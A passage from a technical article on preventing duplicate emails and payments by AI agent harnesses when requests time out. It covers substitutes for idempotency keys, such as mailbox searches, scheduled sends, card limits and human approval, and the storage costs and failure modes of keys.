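The harness should also save the time of the first attempt. If it still has no clear answer as the 24 hours run out, it should stop and ask a person.

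Now the model writes the email. The harness saves the text, adds the reference "Receipt 1047" to the subject line and sends the email. This request times out too, and the harness has no key that would make it safe to retry.

### Substitutes for a missing key

The harness can search the Sent folder for the reference. If it finds "Receipt 1047", the email has been sent. If it finds nothing, the email may still be on its way, as in Li's late-commit runs. Two processes can also search at the same moment, find nothing and both send the email. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that their wrapper has this gap when a service doesn't accept keys.

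For a receipt, the harness might wait five minutes, search again and then resend the saved text with the same reference. At worst, the supplier gets two identical emails and can see that they concern the same payment. If an email asks somebody to act, as in the warehouse example, the harness should check with a person before resending it.

Some email services can hold a message for a set time and let the sender cancel it. At 9:00, the harness could schedule the receipt for 9:15 and, if that request times out, list the scheduled messages at 9:10. If it finds two copies, it cancels one. This method lets the harness check what the email service has accepted, unlike the holding systems described earlier, which keep an action inside the agent's own software. The method fails if a slow request reaches the service after 9:10 or if the cancellation arrives too late. It also delays every receipt by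 15 minutes.

Limits work better for payments than for emails. If a payment service doesn't accept keys, the company could give the agent a card with a $500 limit, and the card company would decline a second $500 charge. The limit has to be less than twice the payment, since a $1,200 limit would allow two $500 charges. A limit on the number of payments, such as one per supplier per day, catches duplicates of any size but also blocks payment of a second genuine invoice that day.

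The limit should also be enforced as close to the payment step as possible, because a harness that counts only the model's tool calls misses retries by the HTTP client.

The last substitute is human approval, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. For approval to prevent duplicates, the prompt should show relevant history, such as that the agent requested the same $500 supplier payment two minutes ago and never got an answer. Each approval also has to cover only one attempt, because lower-level software might otherwise repeat the request. Constant prompts are tiring, and the MCP blog reports that developers of autonomous agents tend to regard them as friction.

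### What keys cost

A service has to store each key with its response. If each record takes 5 kilobytes, a service that handles a million payments a day needs 5 gigabytes to keep records for 24 hours and 150 gigabytes for 30 days. Most payment companies can afford that, but the cost grows with the number of servers that need access to the records.

Storing responses for less time saves money but leaves late retries unprotected. Deel, a payroll company, keeps responses for 24 hours, so an agent restored from a two-day-old checkpoint could make a second payment even if it sends the right key.

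Keys also add some delay, because the harness has to save the action before sending it and the service has to look up the key before acting. Each step usually takes milliseconds, which is negligible next to a payment that takes seconds. The delay can be longer when two requests with the same key arrive at once, because in Kaithapuram's design the second waits for the first to finish.

The most serious error occurs when the service suppresses a genuine payment because two invoices share a key. The shared key can go unnoticed until a company changes services. Suppose the company pays the same supplier $500 on the first of every month, with keys made from the supplier's name and the amount. This works with a service that keeps keys for 24 hours. If the company moves to one that keeps them for 30 days, the key from 1 February is still stored on 1 March, 28 days later. The service then returns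 February's receipt instead of paying the supplier.

When two different payments share a key, the second may never be made, which is harder to spot than a duplicate because a duplicate at least appears on a bank statement. Deel adds a header to each repeated response with the ID of the original request. If the harness receives a response with that header but has no record of an earlier attempt, two actions may share a key, and the harness should ask someone to check before it marks the invoice as paid.
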